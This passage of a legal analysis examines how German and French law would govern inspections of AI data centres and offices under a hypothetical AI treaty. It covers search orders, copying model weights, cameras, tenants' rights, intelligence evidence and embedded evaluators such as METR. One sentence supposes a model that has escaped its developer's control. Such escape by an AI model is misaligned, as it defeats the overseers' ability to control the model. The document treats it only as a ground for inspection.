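On a routine visit, inspectors walk along the racks and compare serial numbers with the register. This counts as an inspection because the host has already disclosed the figures. The inspectors learn which machines are there but not what the tenant is doing with them, and the host may be unable to open the tenant's logs.

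A challenge inspection is much closer to a search, even if the inspectors only look round during business hours. Inspectors who enter a server hall to find a hidden training run have a definite target, as the police did in the 2025 deportation case. A court might be more lenient about business premises, but a careful escort team would apply for an order as soon as the request arrived.

The state that made the accusation may want to send an observer. The Bundestag's *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994), the government's bill for the chemical weapons act, lets an observer accompany the inspectors only as far as the head of the escort team allows. This limit would matter a great deal to an AI company, because the observer might come from a country whose developers compete with it.

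If the host locks the gate during business hours, the police can enforce the right of entry without a judge. They cannot then break open a storeroom to look for undeclared chips. At night, inspectors can enter only if there is an acute danger or they have a search order, unless technicians normally work in the hall at that hour.

#### Copies and cameras

The 1994 bill lets chemical inspectors read a company's records but does not mention copying them. An AI act that reused this wording would leave it unclear whether inspectors could copy a training log. The bill also lets inspectors keep containers of photographs, plans and other information at certain licensed plants. An AI act could adapt this by letting them leave a sealed disk at the data centre and return to it later.

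Model weights need stricter rules, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The 2025 draft treaty forbids inspectors from taking data out of a training facility. It also requires the state to give the technical body saved versions of the model on request, so the weights could still leave the facility. A German court would ask whether testing the model on the host's machines would have been enough.

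A permanent camera raises a separate constitutional problem, because Article 13(4) requires a judge's order and an acute danger before the state can use technical means to monitor a *Wohnung*, a term that includes business premises. Parliament had bugging in mind, but the paragraph's wording is not limited to hidden devices, so a company could argue that an inspector's camera needs a judge's order. The government would reply that the paragraph covers surveillance of people, not a visible camera pointed at a rack. A power meter would be easier to defend, because it records no conversations or faces.

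### Does the host or the tenant hold the right?

Article 13 protects whoever holds the space. The American developer has no rooms near Frankfurt, so the host holds the right and can waive it by letting the inspectors in, even if the developer objects. Volkswagen similarly did not hold the space when prosecutors searched its lawyers' offices.

If the developer instead rents a locked cage inside the building, installs its own servers and controls who enters, it has a much stronger claim to be the holder of that space, and the host's consent should not be enough for a search. But an American company still cannot invoke Article 13. A German subsidiary that really runs itself could invoke it, so the developer would benefit from having such a subsidiary sign the lease.

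The tenant has more protection under the European Convention. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of all the data on a server that three companies shared. The Strasbourg court accepted that this interfered with all three companies' rights under Article 8, but found no violation because the procedure had enough safeguards. Ordinary German law might also help. Under the Bundestag bill, the escort team must consider the interests of the company that has to tolerate the inspection and of others whom it affects, which would seem to include a tenant whose logs are at stake.

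The more serious problem for the inspectors is that the tenant may have no duties under the law. The chemical weapons act binds the holder of the premises and the plant's operator, but in a rented data centre the host may be both. If the tenant has encrypted its logs, the host can comply with every order and the inspectors will still learn nothing about the training run. An AI act must therefore also bind the company that controls the software, wherever that company is.

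### The Paris office

| What happens | Who gives the order | Is a judge needed? | What officials must show | Who can complain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visit by day | Head of the escort team | No, if the company agrees | The company is declared and the visit falls within the mandate | The company, in the administrative courts |
| Challenge inspection by day | Liberties judge, if officials want to use force | Yes, unless the company agrees | Facts supporting the suspicion | The company, before the first president |
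| Refusal at the door | Liberties judge | Yes | The refusal and the reasons for the visit | The company, before the first president |
| Visit at night | Liberties judge | Yes, to be safe | Why officials cannot wait until morning | The company, before the first president |
| Copying logs or weights | Liberties judge, if the company objects | Yes, if the company objects | A link to the suspected run | The company, and others whose files officials take |
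| Permanent monitoring device | Head of the escort team, under a specific clause | Not clearly | Why the device is necessary and what it records | The company, in the administrative courts |

The office contains few chips, so inspectors come mainly to read and ask questions. The escort team should tell the manager about the right to refuse the inspection, as the Conseil d'État required in the Inter Confort case. The act must also specify whether engineers must answer, since French tax officials may question only staff who consent.

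In a challenge inspection, a refusal would warn the company that officials are about to go to a judge. The act could let officials apply to the judge beforehand, as the data protection authority can when someone might destroy documents. The act should also expressly cover data that staff can open from the office, as the tax procedure code does. Otherwise the inspectors may not be able to reach evidence stored in another country.

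Officials rarely need to visit at night, because every 24-hour period includes normal daytime hours, except perhaps at weekends. A statute that allowed entry at any hour would be risky after the Constitutional Council's ruling on customs visits to ships.

Copying files raises more legal difficulty once the copies leave the country. In *Vinci*, the European Court of Human Rights required a remedy that can ensure wrongly copied files are completely deleted. A French judge can order a French authority to delete them but could not easily enforce such an order against an international inspectorate with immunity and headquarters abroad. The safest solution is for French officials to keep disputed copies under seal until the deadline for a complaint has passed or a court has ruled.

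Permanent monitoring in an office would mostly record people. Scher suggests software on employees' work devices, with inspectors overseeing it. The software might record everything an engineer types, including private messages and letters to a lawyer. The Constitutional Council would probably accept a meter on a server more readily, even if parliament called both verification devices.

### Can a judge decide within 24 hours?

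Suppose a request for a challenge inspection reaches Berlin and Paris at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday. Both governments must provide access by 6 p.m. on Wednesday.

A judge can sign an order within 24 hours. The judge in the BT Home case did so on the day of the application, and a 2019 ruling of the German Constitutional Court requires a judge to be on call every day from six in the morning until nine at night. Local courts normally provide that judge, but the chemical weapons act sends applications to the regional court, which has days to decide under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI act with a 24-hour deadline should send applications to a court with a judge on call.

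The deadline leaves the judge less time to examine the evidence. The judges in *Ravon* had the same problem with their long files. A judge in an AI case might have to understand chip clusters and power readings overnight. A technical adviser chosen by the court in advance would help, as would a short application that states what the evidence does not show.

Waiting for a judge is also riskier than in a chemical inspection. Officials can watch a warehouse's gates because drums have to leave by road, but a developer can delete a log or send weights abroad without anyone leaving the building. Under German law, that risk alone does not amount to danger in delay. The act should therefore let the escort team order the company to preserve its data and seal particular machines until the judge decides. Cutting off a whole data centre would usually go too far, because other customers use it too.

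### Is a forbidden training run an acute danger?

Under German law this matters mainly for entry outside business hours and into homes. German police law generally accepts a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater, so a fairly small chance of an uncontrolled AI killing many people might be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

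But exceeding a computing limit does not show that such a catastrophe is likely. The authors set their limit low to leave a margin for better training methods, and they estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. A run slightly above the limit is therefore weak evidence of an acute danger. The draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. A German statute could rely on that presumption to impose a fine, but not to meet the constitutional requirement of a danger.

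The speed of the run also matters. By the authors' figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would need about twelve days and 10,000 just over one day. Inspectors would have plenty of time to find a judge if the site were small, but a large site could finish the run before they arrive. Even at a large site, the government could order the company to stop the run without entering the building.

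A court would be more likely to find an acute danger if officials had evidence about the model itself, for example that it had already escaped its developer's control or that the company was training it to design weapons. The court should not accept the 1994 argument that a suspected treaty breach is enough on its own.

### Can secret intelligence satisfy a judge?

Much of the evidence for a challenge inspection would come from foreign intelligence services. They may refuse to say how they learned of a run, or share a report with the German or French government only if that government shows it to nobody else. Scher and colleagues mention this restriction, known as the third-party rule, as a possible model for protecting sensitive information, and note that it can keep information even from oversight bodies.

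A German judge who is told only that a friendly service suspects a forbidden run has no facts to assess. A report that names the building, the dates and the approximate number of chips is better, especially if German officials can confirm part of it, for example by comparing the site's electricity use with the register or checking purchase records for chips. The judge could then rely mainly on evidence that the company can challenge later. In a 2020 ruling on Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Constitutional Court required that the third-party rule not obstruct independent oversight. The ruling supports negotiating an exception for judges in the treaty, although it was not about search orders.

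French administrative courts accept unsigned intelligence notes, called *notes blanches*, if they are precise and the other side can contest them. A liberties judge might accept one too. But in 2013 the Constitutional Council objected to tax searches based on information regardless of its origin, because the authorities might have obtained it illegally. A judge who cannot learn where the information came from can hardly rule out illegality, so independent confirmation matters in France as well.

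Approval by the treaty organisation would not solve the problem. In EU competition cases, a national judge can leave most of the review to the EU's courts, but the hypothetical treaty has no court. Scher's international judge could do that review, but would need access to the intelligence and enough independence to refuse a request from a powerful member state.

### Access by contract

A developer can avoid many of these questions by inviting evaluators in. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that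 Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. This gives METR more freedom than it had in June, when it evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published text (METR 2026).

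The same arrangement would be lawful in Frankfurt or Paris without a judge's approval, because the company consents. Evaluators who work in an office for months can also learn things that inspectors visiting for a few days would miss, such as whether staff follow the safety rules when they are busy. The host of a data centre would have to consent separately if the evaluators wanted to see the machines.

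The company can limit what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing. That safeguard is useful to readers who trust METR, but it would be less useful to a rival government, which would want to check the evidence itself.

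SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies. The first objection is more serious for a treaty, because a company with something to hide can end its contract with the inspectors just when they most need to get in, and a secret project would never sign one.

Contracts could still replace some routine visits if the treaty organisation approved the evaluators and received their full findings. But if German officials fined companies for refusing to sign, the access would no longer count as voluntary, and Article 13 would apply again.

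### What the implementing acts would need

Both countries would still need a statute for companies that refuse. The German act would have to do at least the following:

- State which places inspectors may enter, for what purpose and at what times, and name Article 13 wherever the act restricts it.
- Bind the host, the operator of the machines and the tenant. A foreign tenant should have to appoint someone in Germany who can open its logs.
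- Give the escort team the power to issue orders. The Deutscher Bundestag bill on nuclear tests is a better model here than the chemical weapons bill, because it expressly lets inspectors act only "after a corresponding order".
- Require a judge's order for searches, based on facts, and set up a procedure for examining intelligence.
- Say when officials may copy data, where they keep the copies and who can have them deleted.
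- Limit permanent devices to declared sites and provide for a judge's order if a device could record people. The chemical weapons bill requires the authorities to hear a company before they negotiate an inspection agreement for its plant. An AI act could do the same before anyone installs a camera.
- Make the state liable for leaks, and set fines high enough to matter. The fines for refusing a chemical weapons inspection would mean little to a large AI developer.

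The French act would need similar rules on places, data and tenants. It should also require that companies be told of their right to refuse, and let officials apply to the liberties judge in advance if a warning would endanger the evidence. The judge needs a real test, which in a routine inspection could be whether the site and the questions fall within the mandate. In a challenge inspection, the test should include whether the facts support the suspicion.

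After *Ravon*, the company must be able to appeal against the order and complain about the search, with a full review of the facts in both cases. The order should explain how the company can reach the judge during the search. The act should require officials to seal copies of lawyers' letters and of files unrelated to the treaty on request, whereas in competition cases officials can choose whether to do so.

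The treaty should also specify what information a company must give the inspectors, because the blocking statute's exception for treaties protects the company only when it discloses information the treaty requires. French officials should stay with the inspectors throughout. A clause that let inspectors work alone would require fewer staff, but after the 1999 decision it could force France to amend its constitution before ratifying the treaty.
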